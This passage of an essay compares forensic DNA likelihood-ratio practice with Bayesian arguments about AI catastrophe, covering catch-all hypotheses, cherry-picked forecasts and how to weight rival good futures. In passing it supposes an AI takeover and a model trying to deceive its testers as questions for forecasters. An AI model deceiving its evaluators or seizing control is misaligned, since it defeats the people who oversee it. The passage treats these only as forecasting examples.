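The brother has counterparts in arguments about AI. A single good future with a small weight limits how large the ratio can be, as a catch-all does. If that future has 1% of the weight of "no catastrophe" and the evidence would be 50% likely in it, the ratio can't be above 200. Anyone who reports a very large ratio should therefore look for the rival scenario that fits the evidence best.

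The database dispute has a counterpart in AI forecasting. After an AI incident, a commentator may search a hundred published forecasts and find one that predicted it. Suppose each forecast is equally likely to be right, and the incident is certain under the matching forecast, impossible under the other 99, and 1% likely if no forecast is right. The ratio for the matching forecast against "none is right" is 100, but the ratio for "one of these forecasts is right" against "none is right" is only 1. The commentator therefore has good evidence about which forecast to trust if one of them is right, but no evidence that one of them is.

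The numbers are much harder to transfer to AI. Forensic laboratories calculate a stranger's match probability from allele counts in samples of real populations, and a brother's from those counts and the rules of inheritance. Two laboratories may use different models, but Gill and colleagues expect validated models based on similar principles to give broadly similar ratios, and ask for an investigation when the results differ widely. Nobody has a sample of civilisations that built advanced AI, so the 0.8 probability of the laboratory's report before an open takeover can't come from counting.

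Forensic scientists also have more information for setting the weights. They can count the people in a town or ask whether a suspect has brothers, although this doesn't settle who is likely to commit a burglary. In principle, they can list every possible source of a sample. *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition* gives a formula that sums the contributions of everyone who might have left the sample, each with their own prior odds and match probability, and notes that the sum could include everyone on Earth. A question about the source of some DNA therefore needs no catch-all hypothesis, unlike a comparison of "AI catastrophe" with its denial.

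Lund and Iyer's remedy would also be hard to apply. Forensic examiners can compare thousands of samples from known sources, but people who estimate likelihoods for AI scenarios can build a track record only on questions whose answers will become known, such as whether the next model will try to deceive its testers. That record would not test their estimate of how often such deception comes before a catastrophe.

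The courtroom procedure is easier to copy. A defendant who says his brother did it tells the scientist which alternative to evaluate. People who expect AI to go well could likewise say which good future they have in mind, and how much weight they give it, before anyone calculates a ratio against their view.
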